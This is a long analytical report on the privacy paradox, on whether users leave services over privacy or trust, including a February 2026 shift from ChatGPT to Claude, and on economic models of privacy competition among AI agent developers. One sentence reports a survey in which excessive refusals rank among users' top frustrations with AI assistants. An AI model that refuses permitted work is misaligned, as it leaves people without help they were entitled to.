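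People also seem to notice which disclosures could hurt them. In Tufekci's study of social media profiles, many people listed their favourite films, their politics and even their sexual orientation, but they were more careful with phone numbers and addresses. The odds that a man listed his phone number were three times those for a woman, probably because women expected more unwanted contact, which seems a sensible judgment about risk.

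Survey answers and the wallet results both count against this explanation. In a 2019 Pew survey cited in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026), 81% of respondents thought the risks of the overall exchange outweighed the benefits. In the wallet study, a student who had weighed up the options would have chosen the same one wherever it appeared. *The privacy paradox* (Barth and de Jong, 2017), a review of the research, concluded that people sometimes weigh the risks and benefits before disclosing information, and sometimes do little to assess the risks.

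### Putting protection off

Another possibility is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate drawbacks and benefits. Changing a privacy setting takes ten minutes this evening, while the harm it prevents may be years away. A person with this bias may sincerely want to change the setting but keep putting it off.

Cofone tested this idea against a rival one, that people disclose because they cannot judge the risk. In the experiment, 357 Americans could choose a $7 Starbucks voucher and let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or choose a $5 voucher and keep those details unpublished. They could decide immediately or wait a week for more details about the website. One group lost a dollar by waiting, another lost a dollar by deciding immediately, and a control group lost nothing either way.

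The reasoning is that people who know they are easily tempted will pay to restrict their own choices, while people who are unsure of the risk will pay to keep their options open. In the experiment, 14.4% gave up a dollar to wait, and 10% gave one up to lock in the private voucher. When choosing immediately cost a dollar, 60.8% waited, compared with 21.8% of the control group. Cofone concludes that uncertainty matters more than temptation.

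That conclusion goes further than the data support. The first comparison is between 17 people and 12, a difference that chance could easily produce. The shift towards waiting was large, but waiting also earned people a dollar more than choosing at once, and many may simply have wanted the dollar. All the vouchers arrived later, so nobody was offered an immediate reward, which is when present bias is strongest. And people who do not realise that they procrastinate will not pay for help with it.

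Evidence on defaults is stronger, though it does not settle why people keep them. Solove cites a survey in which only 0.5% of bank customers had used their right to opt out of data sharing. *Designing Consent*, a field experiment with cookie banners by Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, found that many people closed the banner without choosing anything, so the default applied. Some may have meant to choose later, and others may have reasonably judged that another banner wasn't worth ten seconds of their time.

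### Not knowing what happens to the data

People can't protect themselves against practices they have never heard of. In another Pew survey that Cofone cites, 67% of US adults said they understand little to nothing about what companies do with their data. Cofone argues that even someone who values privacy and reasons well will choose to avoid a small but certain nuisance over a vague, distant harm.

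Erlei and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their simulated shop, where vague odds of a data leak made people less willing to use an AI system. The two results may be compatible, because the shoppers were unsure only about the probability of a loss, not its size or timing. Someone who connects an inbox to an agent is unsure of all three, and may never trace the harm to the agent. Some people may also prefer not to know the risk. Erlei and colleagues cite an experiment by Sachs and Schnurr in which participants avoided learning the odds of a privacy violation when it involved a loss.

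Ignorance seems to be only part of the problem, because informing people doesn't always change what they do. The Berlin shoppers had signed a statement that their data would go to an unknown buyer, and they answered Luci's questions anyway. In a 2019 study that Solove describes, smartphone users with technical backgrounds and an above-average understanding of the risks were still unwilling to pay for privacy. But the privacy ratings in the battery experiment did change what people bought, and so did the extra text about bitcoin wallets.

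One difference is that the battery and wallet buyers could choose a more private option, while the Berlin shoppers had only one shop and could respond to the warning only by saying less or leaving. Information seems to help most when it shows people how products differ as they are choosing. It also has to be accurate, and Erlei and colleagues note that Apple's privacy labels for apps have not always matched the apps' actual policies.

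### Giving up

Some people know roughly what happens to their data and dislike it, but do nothing because they think nothing will work. Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper called this resignation in *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, their 2015 report on a survey of American adults. They classed more than half of respondents as resigned, meaning that these people wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but believed they had already lost it. On this account, a person who hands over data for a supermarket discount may do so because they expect the supermarket to get the data anyway, not because they think the trade is fair.

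Solove considers it rational for people to give up on managing their privacy. Thousands of organisations hold data about a typical person, combine it and analyse it for years, and nobody could read all their policies or keep all their settings up to date. Protecting one account carefully does little about the rest. This argument fits advertising data well but is weaker for a single sensitive item, such as a medical letter, where refusing once to share it can make a real difference.

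Resignation is also hard to detect from behaviour, because resigned and contented users make the same choices. Surveys can separate them, but they rely on stated attitudes, which the paradox gives us reason to doubt. A better test would offer resigned people a protection they believed in and see whether they took it. The privacy label in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues comes close, but the researchers guaranteed that it worked, and a resigned person is unlikely to believe the same guarantee from a company.

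### Design that steers

Companies can also arrange a screen so that the choice they prefer is the easiest. The evidence for this is unusually good because researchers can vary the screen at random and keep everything else the same. When Farronato and colleagues put some of the options on their cookie banners behind extra clicks, people shifted strongly towards the options that were still easy to reach. In the MIT experiment, the order of a list was enough to change what people chose.

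*Contextual Consent*, a July 2026 article that draws on a field experiment at a large online platform, reports that people's consent decisions also affect later ones. An agent that asks for access to the inbox, then the calendar, then the payment card could easily benefit from this effect, or lose by it if the first request puts people off.

Steering doesn't explain the whole paradox. When Farronato and colleagues showed people banners without steering, they still accepted all cookies more than half the time. A neutral design isn't always possible either, since some wallet has to come first in a list. Solove adds that extra steps can discourage people from sharing data as well as from protecting it. A developer who wanted users to disclose less could therefore use the same techniques.

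### Is the paradox a myth?

Solove thinks most of these explanations address a puzzle that does not exist. People who tell a survey that they value privacy are making a general statement about its importance. If they then give a shop their address for a dollar off, they are judging a particular risk, based on what that shop will probably do with the address. They would refuse the same offer from a stalker. A person can also share a great deal and still value the right to refuse, or care about privacy because other people need it.

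A survey by Lancelot Miltgen, Crossler and Mahid offers some direct support for this. Asking about willingness to disclose information in general produced different findings from asking about specific kinds. The point also applies to the Berlin DVD buyers. Solove notes that European data protection law bound the shop, so the students may have seen little danger in telling it their income. That would explain why they wouldn't pay a euro to avoid doing so. It explains less well why some students chose the branch that asked for their income even at equal prices, though most of them disliked how it handled privacy.

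Solove's argument less readily explains the findings of Norberg and her colleagues, who compared intentions and behaviour for the same items of data. It also doesn't easily explain the wallet choices. A wallet exposes the same payments to the same people whether it is listed first or third, so its position should not affect a judgment about risk. Solove would reply that people make these judgments quickly, based on whatever is on their minds, and that even a nearly identical situation can produce a different answer. That may well be true. But if the order of a list counts as a new context, the argument shows that people's choices are unstable rather than that they are assessing risk, and this instability is roughly what researchers meant by a paradox.

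Solove is right that nobody can infer from a one-euro discount how much people value privacy. This matters a great deal to lawmakers because it removes a common argument against regulation, but it helps developers less. An agent's users also choose in a particular context, on a sign-up screen with a task waiting, and a developer earns no revenue from values that don't affect what they do there.

### From shopping bots to AI assistants

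The Berlin experiment showed a problem that also arises with conversational AI, although Luci's questions were multiple choice and current assistants can ask about anything. Only 3 of the 171 shoppers avoided the conversation. Those who particularly disliked profiling tried to manage it by repeatedly breaking off to check whether Luci's recommendations were good enough yet, but they ended up answering about as many questions as most of the others. Afterwards, even people who had expressed privacy concerns said they felt personally addressed and supported.

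Erlei and colleagues write that people are increasingly motivated to share personal information in conversations with language models, and that little is known about how uncertainty affects their privacy decisions. In their experiment, vague risks deterred people before they had seen what the AI system could do. Participants later received a take-it-or-leave-it offer from a pricing algorithm. The threat of a leak did not in itself affect how they bargained, but those who were unsure whether the algorithm would charge them more bargained less aggressively and did worse as a result.

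The two experiments suggest that concern about privacy may affect whether people start using an assistant more than what they tell it afterwards. If so, a developer could lose cautious customers at sign-up and still learn almost everything about the rest. The experiments are 25 years apart and neither used a modern chatbot, so this is a hypothesis. It would explain why a company's customers can look indifferent to privacy in usage data, since many of the people who cared about it would never have signed up.

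### What each explanation means for a developer

Suppose the developer of an AI travel agent adds a setting that limits it to travel-related email. If people are already happy with the trade they are making, few will turn the setting on, mostly people with something specific to protect. In that case there is little unmet demand, and the developer would do better to spend the money on making the agent better at finding cheap flights.

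If the problem is present bias, many users will approve of the setting, intend to turn it on and never do so. Making it the default would protect nearly all of them. But it might not bring in much money, because people who don't act on their preferences are unlikely to switch providers over them either.

If people act this way out of ignorance, developers who preserve user control have a larger opportunity. People who did not know that an agent could read their whole inbox might choose one that doesn't, provided they see the difference while comparing products and believe it. An explanation on the developer's own website will not achieve that, especially if a careless rival can publish a similar one.

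Resigned users will be the slowest to respond to promises of control, because they have heard such promises before. They might be easier to win over with a new kind of product, before they have handed over years of data and concluded that it is too late. They would also need to see the control work, for instance by blocking the agent from their doctor's messages and watching it fail to open one.

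If interface design is the main reason people don't act on their concern for privacy, the demand exists, but whoever designs the interface decides whether it affects the market. A developer who presents the choice fairly will see more users restrict the agent and may earn less from their data. A rival who hides the same setting three menus down keeps the data and can cite the setting's low use as proof that nobody wants it.

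## Do people leave a service over privacy or trust?

A developer could lose users over a breach of privacy or trust even if few of them would have paid to prevent it, because moving from one free service to another costs no money. In the best-documented episodes, many people cut back or added a rival service, but far fewer left for good.

### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Critics responded with a #DeleteFacebook campaign. Pew Research Center's *Americans are changing their relationship with Facebook* (2018) reports on a survey of adult US users that May and June. In it, 26% said they had deleted the app from their phones in the past year and 42% said they had stopped checking the site for several weeks or more, with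 some doing both. 54% had changed their privacy settings. Among users under 30, 44% had deleted the app, compared with 12% of those 65 and over.

These answers overstate how many people left. Someone who deletes the app still has an account and can open Facebook in a browser. Pew also asked about the previous 12 months, most of which came before the scandal.

Facebook's reported user counts barely changed in 2018. It had 185 million daily users in the US and Canada in each of the first three quarters and 186 million in the fourth. In Europe the number fell from 282 million to 279 million and then 278 million, before returning to 282 million in the fourth quarter. Part of that dip came from a change in counting in the third quarter, when Facebook removed some activity that it had misclassified. Without the change, its European figure for that quarter would have been 284 million. By September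 2019 Facebook had 1.62 billion daily users worldwide, 9% more than a year earlier, and its quarterly revenue had grown by 29%. Much of the growth in users came from Asia. Fortune (2019) traced the increase at the end of 2018 mainly to India, Indonesia and the Philippines.

But a daily user count doesn't measure how much each person uses Facebook. The Guardian's *Facebook Usage Falling After Privacy Scandals, Data Suggests* reported that likes, shares and posts fell by almost 20% after April 2018, according to the analytics firm Mixpanel. Activity partly recovered over the summer and rose briefly around the US midterm elections, and the figures don't establish how much of the decline was due to the scandal. In interviews for *Should I Stay or Should I Leave?*, Brown (2020) found that none of the interviewees had left Facebook permanently because of Cambridge Analytica, though several used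 it less. Many saw giving up personal data as a requirement of using social media.

Facebook is also unusually hard to leave, because a user's friends would have to move too. The traveller from Denver doesn't need friends or colleagues to use the same travel agent. Facebook's steady numbers may therefore understate how readily people would leave an AI agent after a comparable scandal.

### WhatsApp and Apple's tracking prompt

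Users reacted faster in January 2021, when WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, told them to accept new terms or lose access. Many thought Facebook would read their private messages, although the changes mainly concerned messages to businesses. Pavel Durov, founder of the rival app Telegram, said 25 million people joined it within 72 hours. Signal, a non-profit messaging app, gained so many users that its service failed for a day. WhatsApp postponed its deadline from February to May.

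WhatsApp still grew, from about two billion users in 2020 to more than three billion by 2025. People can install a second messaging app for free without deleting the first. Some of those who left may have ended up with less privacy, since WhatsApp encrypts private chats so that the company cannot read them, while Telegram does this only in chats that users set up as secret.

People refuse data collection far more often when refusing takes one tap. Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, and apps can't lock out people who say no. Early on, the analytics firm Flurry estimated that about one in twenty US users agreed, while its competitor AppsFlyer estimated that more than a third of users did. The firms measured different apps and counted users differently, but by either estimate most people refused.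 Meta told investors in early 2022 that Apple's privacy changes would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion.

The refusals show that most people would rather not be tracked when they are asked and refusing is free and easy. They do not show how strongly people feel, because someone who would pay one cent to avoid tracking taps the same button as someone who would pay $20 a month. The word "track" also sounds unpleasant, which probably raises the number of refusals. Nobody had to switch apps or phones to refuse, so Apple's prompt is good evidence that people want a control in a product they already use, but much weaker evidence that they would choose a product because it has one.

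### Why so few people leave Google

DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, comes closer to testing whether people leave a service over privacy. It is free, it works much like Google, and people can switch to it without their friends switching too. It launched in 2008, and in recent years the traffic-measurement firm StatCounter has put its share of US searches at around 2%. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google and Bing, neither known for privacy, account for 93% of US desktop searches.

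DuckDuckGo's share may be small because people don't mind tracking, prefer Google's results, never think about the choice, or know too little about the alternatives. Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment that separates preference, inattention and inexperience, though they tested switching between Google and Bing.

In March and April 2024, researchers recruited US desktop users, who installed a browser extension that recorded where they searched. Of the 1,461 people who kept it for the full two months, 96% started as Google users. The researchers asked a randomly chosen group of these Google users which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2% chose Bing. If people had been staying with Google merely because changing the setting was a nuisance, many more would have switched.

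Another group was offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks. Afterwards they chose a default search engine, with the same guidance as the first group and no money at stake. Of those offered $10, 58% switched, and a third of the switchers then chose to keep Bing. Using Bing for two weeks seems to have changed their minds. In an exit survey of people who kept it, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

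A third group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. The researchers sent no reminder to change back. Among those who accepted, Bing still had 46% of searches two months later. When the researchers asked people why they had stayed with Bing, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

| What happened to the Google users | Bing's eventual share of the whole group's searches |
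|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to their search engine | 1% |
| They had to choose a default | 2.5% |
| They could earn money by using Bing for two weeks, then had to choose | 22% |
| They could earn $10 by making Bing the default for two days, with no later choice | 40% |

The gap between the second and third rows comes mostly from experience with Bing. The last row also reflects inattention, because people who preferred Google could keep using Bing without ever deciding to.

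Allcott and colleagues then built a model to estimate the size of each cause. In simplified form, the share of people who choose a rival over their default is (1 − φ) × S(Δ − σ). Here φ is the fraction who never pay attention to the choice, Δ is how much better or worse people believe the rival to be, and σ is the effort of switching. S is the fraction of attentive people who would choose the rival at that level of Δ − σ, given their own tastes. A competitor can therefore have a small share because it is worse, because people wrongly think it is worse, because switching takes effort, or because few people pay attention to the choice.

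The researchers estimated that switching costs were negligible but that 34% of users were persistently inattentive. The median user of Google's Chrome browser would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after trying it. That 21-cent difference matters because so many people are nearly indifferent. A $1 offer raised Bing's share to 31% while the payment lasted. But others have strong preferences, and even a $25 offer raised Bing's share only to 74%.

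The model predicts that Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if everyone paid attention, switched without effort and knew how good Bing was. Google would still have about three quarters of the market, so preference explains most of its lead. Asking people to choose a search engine when they install Chrome would add only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share. Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 points, but users would be worse off by the equivalent of $73 each per year, because many would keep using a search engine they liked less.

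The participants were paid survey-takers, who may be more willing than most people to change their habits for money. They all searched on desktop computers, and switching may be harder on a phone. Three of the five researchers had previously worked at Microsoft Research. Microsoft supplied data from Bing, but those data were used in a separate part of the analysis and do not affect the experimental results in the table.

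Allcott and colleagues also asked about privacy. Google users initially rated Google 0.6 points above Bing on a scale from −2 to 2. After they had used Bing for two weeks, that gap shrank by almost 0.5 points, even though using a search engine for two weeks reveals almost nothing about what its owner does with the data. For some participants, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results. Their view of Bing's privacy improved less, although the difference was only borderline significant. People seem to judge privacy partly by how familiar a product is and how well it works, so a newcomer that protects its users better may start with a worse reputation for privacy than the market leader.

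The scrambled results made people think less of Bing, but the researchers could not detect an effect on how many people used it. Their best estimate was a drop of 3.4 percentage points, though the true drop could be as large as nine. If people barely react when search results get visibly worse, a gradual change in how a company handles their data is unlikely to make many leave.

### From ChatGPT to Claude

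A dispute over military contracts set off the most visible movement of users between AI assistants so far. On Friday 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude. OpenAI then announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. On Saturday, Claude became the most downloaded app in the US (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026).

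The statistic that spread furthest came from the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day, to about four times Friday's number. Lee did not give the number of uninstalls, so the total may still have been small.

Use of ChatGPT changed much less. Its daily US users fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but were only 2% below the previous week's level. Its US downloads rose by 14% on Friday and fell by 13% on Saturday, returning roughly to Thursday's level. Claude's US downloads doubled over Friday and Saturday, but from a low base, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's.

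Estimates of how many people left ChatGPT are rough. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT claimed more than 700,000 pledges to cancel subscriptions, according to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*, and later claimed 2.5 million signatures. These are the organisers' own counts, and people who sign don't always cancel. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) compares the campaign with ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users, of whom 2.5 million would be less than 0.3%. It also considers a loss of 10 million users, 5% of them subscribers. If each subscriber paid $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month. Over a full year, that would be about 0.4% of its $30 billion revenue target for that year.

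Surveys give a better idea of how many people came to Claude. Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the pollster Ipsos asked representative samples of US adults which AI services they had used in the past week. Claude's share rose from 3.0% in the first days of March to 4.4% in mid-March, and was 4.3% in early April. A rise of 1.4 percentage points would be three to four million adults, but each estimate depends on only 50 to 90 Claude users, so the true rise could be much smaller or larger. The first survey also took place several days after the Pentagon news, so it would already have included the earliest arrivals.

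Many of these people probably kept using ChatGPT as well. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people from technology-focused online communities in late 2025 and found that 82% used two or more assistants. *Three Bets on AIs Future* (Charles River Associates, 2026) describes the audiences of Claude and ChatGPT as growing together, with each assistant gaining users when the other's developer releases a model.

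It is less clear whether the newcomers stayed. Claude's share held up into April, but Epoch AI surveyed different people each time, so new arrivals could have replaced people who had left. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used emailed receipts to follow the same people for six months. Of 2,439 Americans who were paying for both services in December 2025, 24.7% were paying only for Claude by the end of June, compared with 5.0% paying only for ChatGPT. About two thirds still paid for both. But these subscribers had chosen Claude before the Pentagon dispute, so their loyalty is weak evidence of whether people who downloaded it in March stayed.

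ChatGPT was still well ahead by June. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Google's Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%.

### Was privacy the reason?

Privacy and user control were probably minor reasons for the move. The dispute was about what the US military could do with AI models, and it did not change what ChatGPT remembered about its users or what they could switch off. Some people had other grievances, including a $25 million political donation by OpenAI's president, which Axios mentions.

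The timing also points to other causes. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) cites card data from about 28 million US consumers showing that Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026. The steepest rise ran from late January through February, so much of it came before OpenAI's agreement. During those weeks, Anthropic ran Super Bowl adverts mocking the adverts in ChatGPT, and new features gave people practical reasons to subscribe. ChatGPT had also been losing market share for some time, a decline that Nolan's *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (2026) described three weeks before the Pentagon dispute peaked. Alberto puts ChatGPT's share of the US mobile app market at 69.1% in January 2025 and 45.3% a year later, with much of the difference going to Gemini and xAI's Grok.

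A few months earlier, Awan and colleagues had asked Claude users why they chose it. The most important reasons were that it suited their work, gave good answers and came recommended. Privacy wasn't among the nine reasons offered. But when people described their biggest frustration with AI assistants in their own words, privacy was not among the ten most common themes. The top two were invented facts and excessive refusals.

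Still, the dispute almost certainly brought Claude some users. Its downloads rose by 51% on the Saturday, and no new product would explain such a sudden jump. Downloads of Gemini, which was not involved, rose by 9% over the same period. People were responding to the company's conduct, which is closer to trust than to privacy. A developer can gain customers by publicly refusing something, but this refusal was national news, and a careful permission system is unlikely to get the same coverage.

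Such publicity might have lasting effects if using an assistant builds trust in it. In Zou's survey, 76% of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but not used it. Zou can't tell whether using Claude builds trust or whether people who already trust it are more likely to try it. The search experiment supports the first explanation, at least for Bing, because the researchers randomly assigned offers to try it and opinions of it improved afterwards. So a burst of downloads could matter even if most people arrive for reasons unrelated to control. It matters less for privacy, since about 60% of Zou's respondents didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations.

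### Why agents may be harder to leave

A chatbot user can try a rival by opening another browser tab, but someone who leaves an agent after a year may lose everything it has remembered. *The Memory Wars* (2025), a position paper, calls AI memory the most powerful form of lock-in yet, stronger than lock-in to business software. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) adds that someone who has confided in an AI for years may also find it emotionally hard to leave. Both papers are arguments about where the market is heading, and neither measures how many people stay because of memory.

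The evidence is better on what happens to an agent's memory when it moves to another model. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) gave two small open models 48 invented histories, each with 160 questions. They stored the histories in several formats and tested how well one model could use a memory the other had written. Facts in a fixed structure, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", transferred with almost no loss. Notes a model wrote in its own words were less reliable. Accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points or fell by about 13, depending on which model inherited the other's notes.

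In Goyal and Ray's study of model upgrades, which used artificial histories, most of the loss with written notes happened before any move, because the model had left facts out when it summarised the history. A new model could not recover those facts by rewriting the notes, and in all 48 cases it fell short of 90% of the accuracy it would have had with notes of its own. With the original history, it reached that level in 34 of 48 cases in one of the two directions. The same problem should arise when a user changes providers, so a user who exports only an agent's summary may lose details that the full record would have preserved, though larger models may write better notes.

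Developers also store memory in ways that suit their own software. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) explains that moving an agent from one framework to another means rewriting the code that handles its memory or translating its files and prompts.

The traveller would have to replace more than the agent's memory. A new agent also needs access to the mail, calendar and payment card, and new rules about what it may do without asking. If the old agent files an expense claim after every trip, someone has to set that up again. The traveller has also learned where the old agent tends to go wrong, and that knowledge may not apply to a new one. People who just stop using an agent may leave it connected to their inbox, much as people who deleted the Facebook app kept their accounts.

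Inattention may be a bigger obstacle to switching agents than it was to switching search engines. People see a search engine every time they use it, but someone whose agent pays bills in the background has few occasions to wonder whether another would do better, especially if the agent came with their phone or browser.

### Why agents may be easier to leave

Developers want their rivals' customers, so they have a reason to make switching easier by building tools that import those customers' memories. Lee notes that Anthropic had recently released a memory import feature when Claude's downloads jumped. Tom's Guide's *I quit ChatGPT* (2026) describes moving three years of stored history to Claude and Gemini. But these tools can import only what the old provider lets users export, so rules on data portability matter.

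Users also have less to relearn when they switch agents than when they switch most other software. Someone who moves to a new spreadsheet program has to find the commands again, but a traveller can tell any travel agent to "move my Chicago trip to Friday". A capable new agent could also handle some of the switch itself, by reading old bookings to work out which seat the traveller prefers.

People can also switch gradually. In Zou's survey, about 43% of users already relied on different assistants for different tasks. The traveller could let a second agent plan one trip with access to the calendar but not the inbox, and compare the results. In the search experiment, using a rival changed far more people's minds than seeing a choice screen did. An agent that works well with narrow permissions is easier to try this way, because a new customer can test it before trusting it with much.

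## Does more competition produce more privacy?

A traveller who can try a second agent on one trip puts some pressure on the first agent's developer. Economists and lawyers have long disagreed about whether such pressure makes companies treat personal data better. The International Competition Network (2024), an association of competition authorities, sets out four possible relationships between privacy and competition. Evidence from app stores suggests that competition improves privacy only slightly, and mostly where users can see the difference. Competing firms also have a reason to sell privacy protection to the few users who will pay for it and leave everyone else without it.

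### Facebook when it had rivals

People who expect competition to help usually treat privacy as a form of quality, like battery life in a phone. If every product is free, firms can't undercut each other on price and have to compete on quality instead. A firm that has outlasted its rivals can let quality decline.

According to *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (Srinivasan, 2019), MySpace was five times the size of Facebook at the end of 2004, when Facebook had only a million users. Anyone could join MySpace and, by default, see any member's profile. Facebook admitted only people with a university email address and by default showed a profile only to friends and classmates. Its privacy policy ran to about 950 words and promised not to collect private information using cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a browser. Meanwhile, newspapers were blaming MySpace's openness for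 assaults and suicides. By Srinivasan's account, Facebook had overtaken MySpace in the US by mid-2007.

That November, Facebook launched Beacon, which placed Facebook's code on other companies' websites. When someone rented a film from Blockbuster, Facebook posted the rental on their page unless they clicked "No, Thanks" in a box that appeared. Users protested and Beacon failed. Srinivasan describes Facebook backing down over tracking again in 2010. In 2014, when Facebook had more than a billion users and Google was closing its rival network Orkut, Facebook began using people's activity on other websites to target adverts. Srinivasan calls this a monopoly rent, meaning that a company with no serious rivals took more data where another such company might have raised its price.

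The order of events fits the theory, but it can't show that the loss of rivals caused the change. Facebook had gone public two years earlier, and new shareholders give any company a reason to look for revenue. Srinivasan also accepts that a cleaner design, real names and the launch through universities helped Facebook beat MySpace.

Beacon is harder to reconcile with the idea that rivals kept Facebook honest. A Facebook executive told the *New York Times* that the company received no information about users who declined. Within hours, security researcher Stefan Berteau inspected the traffic and found that Facebook's code was sending the company information about those users too, and about people with no Facebook account. Facebook confirmed this a few days later. Competition had rewarded the company for promising privacy, but ordinary users could not check whether it kept the promise.

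A US court has since examined Meta's market power, but its ruling does not settle the argument about 2014. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sued to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, Judge James Boasberg found that the FTC had not proved that Meta holds a monopoly now, whatever power it had when it bought them. He found ample evidence that Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC had also offered surveys of unhappy users as evidence of falling quality. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* explains that the court decided those answers mainly reflected the tone of news coverage.

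If Meta does face strong competition, the theory of privacy as quality suggests that it should be trying to attract users with better privacy. Its recent offer to Europeans, who had to accept personalised adverts or pay, does not look much like an attempt to do that. TikTok and YouTube, which compete with Meta for people's time, also sell adverts.

### Why rivals may not compete on privacy

Akerlof's "The Market for Lemons" gives one reason why more competition may not produce more privacy. Suppose a careful agent is worth $10 a month to a user and costs $8 to run, while a careless one is worth $4 and costs $3. If buyers could tell them apart, both could sell at a profit. If they can't, and half the agents are careful, nobody will pay more than the average value of $7. The careful developer loses $1 on every customer and either leaves the market or becomes careless. Buyers eventually realise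 only careless agents remain, and the price falls to $4. Another careful developer could enter, but buyers would assume its agent was careless too and offer only $4.

Privacy fits this story better than most features do. *Competition and Privacy* (Wang 2026) notes that buyers can usually judge a product's quality but often don't know how a company uses or shares their data. The fit is imperfect because outsiders like Berteau sometimes expose a company's practices, and shoppers in the battery experiment paid more once they could see privacy ratings.

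Firms can also hide a cost that customers could discover with some effort. In 2006 the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson modelled products with a "shrouded" extra, such as a printer whose buyers forget to ask about the price of ink. The travel agent that earns its income from hotel commissions works similarly.

Their reasoning also shows when hiding data collection is more profitable than disclosing it. Suppose hidden collection earns a developer $4 a month from each unaware user, and an aware user can avoid it with $1 worth of effort, perhaps by finding a setting. A developer who discloses the collection can take at most $1 worth from each user, because beyond that everyone would change the setting. A developer who hides it earns $4 from each unaware user and nothing from the others. Hiding therefore earns more as long as over a quarter of users are unaware.

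More rivals don't change that comparison. They force each developer to pass its hidden earnings on to customers as a lower price, which makes an honest competitor look even more expensive. An easy setting that few people know about can help developers keep hiding the collection, because it gives attentive users a reason to stay. If avoiding the collection took $3 worth of effort, hiding it would be profitable only if more than three quarters of users were unaware.

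Even people who understand exactly what they are sharing may sell their data for too little, because other people's data can reveal much of the same information. Suppose two colleagues visit the same clients, and each would lose $10 if hotels learned their travel budget. Either one's data reveals most of the other's budget, so once one has shared, the other loses only $2 more by sharing too. If each expects the other to share, a data company can buy from both for little more than $2 each, although the disclosure costs them $20 in total. If the data is worth $12 to the company, the sale goes ahead even though the colleagues lose $8 more than the company gains.

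*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) sets out this argument formally and concludes that competition between platforms doesn't correct the low price of data and may make people worse off. In the example, a second data company would also have to pay each colleague only for the secrecy they had left. A related problem is that a careful developer can't stop a customer's colleagues from revealing the same facts to a careless developer.

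In 2019 Jay Pil Choi, Doh-Shin Jeon and Byung-Cheol Kim showed that a monopolist can collect too much data even when every user gives informed consent, because each person ignores what their data reveals about others. Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Tan Gan later modelled a broker that buys data from consumers and resells it. In their model, the broker can keep the whole value of the information as the number of consumers grows, because one person's data is worth little once the broker has everyone else's.

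These models assume that data about one person reveals a good deal about another. That seems right for shopping habits and for anything in a shared email thread. It is less true of a medical diagnosis that someone has kept secret, so a developer may find it easier to sell protection for such information.

Advertising more directly penalizes firms that limit their use of personal data. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, the legal scholar Maurice Stucke describes "toxic" competition, in which rivals race to get better at something that harms their users. He cites an estimate by the UK's competition authority that firms earn around 70% less if they give up behavioural advertising, which targets people using data about them, while their competitors keep it. An app that would have made $1 from a user then makes about 30 cents, while its rivals can spend the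 extra 70 cents they earn on better features or finding new customers.

The estimate concerns websites and apps funded by advertising, and it shouldn't be applied directly to an agent that charges a subscription. It is also for a single firm that gives up behavioural advertising while its competitors keep it. If every firm gave it up at once, advertisers would have fewer alternatives, so each firm would probably lose less than 70%. Stucke therefore wants privacy laws that bind all competitors, and expects competition to become more helpful with those laws in place.

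### What if users knew everything?

*Competing with Privacy* (Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane, 2015) models a market without most of these problems. Users know what each firm does with their data, and firms can't change the terms after people sign up. In this market, competition improves privacy in most cases, but it doesn't give everyone a private service.

In the model, a user's benefit from a service is

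v × y × (1 − y − d) − p

Here v is how much the user values the service, y is how much personal information they provide, d is how heavily the firm exploits that information, and p is the price. Providing information improves the service up to a point, and exploiting it makes the service worse. The firm earns p + d × y from each user, so it can make money from the price, the data or both.

Users provide less data when the firm exploits it more. Their best choice is to provide y = (1 − d)/2, where d is the level of exploitation. If the firm exploits nothing, a user provides 1/2 and the service is worth v/4 before subtracting the price. If the firm sets d at 1/2, the user provides only 1/4 and the service is worth v/16. The firm then earns 1/8 from the data, the most it can earn this way.

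A user would pay up to 3v/16 more for the service that exploits none of their data (v/4 instead of v/16). The firm would give up 1/8 by offering that service, so it profits from selling privacy only to people who value the service highly, with v above 2/3. It makes more from the rest by using their data. The careful firm also receives twice as much information from each user, which could be valuable to an agent developer because agents usually work better with more information.

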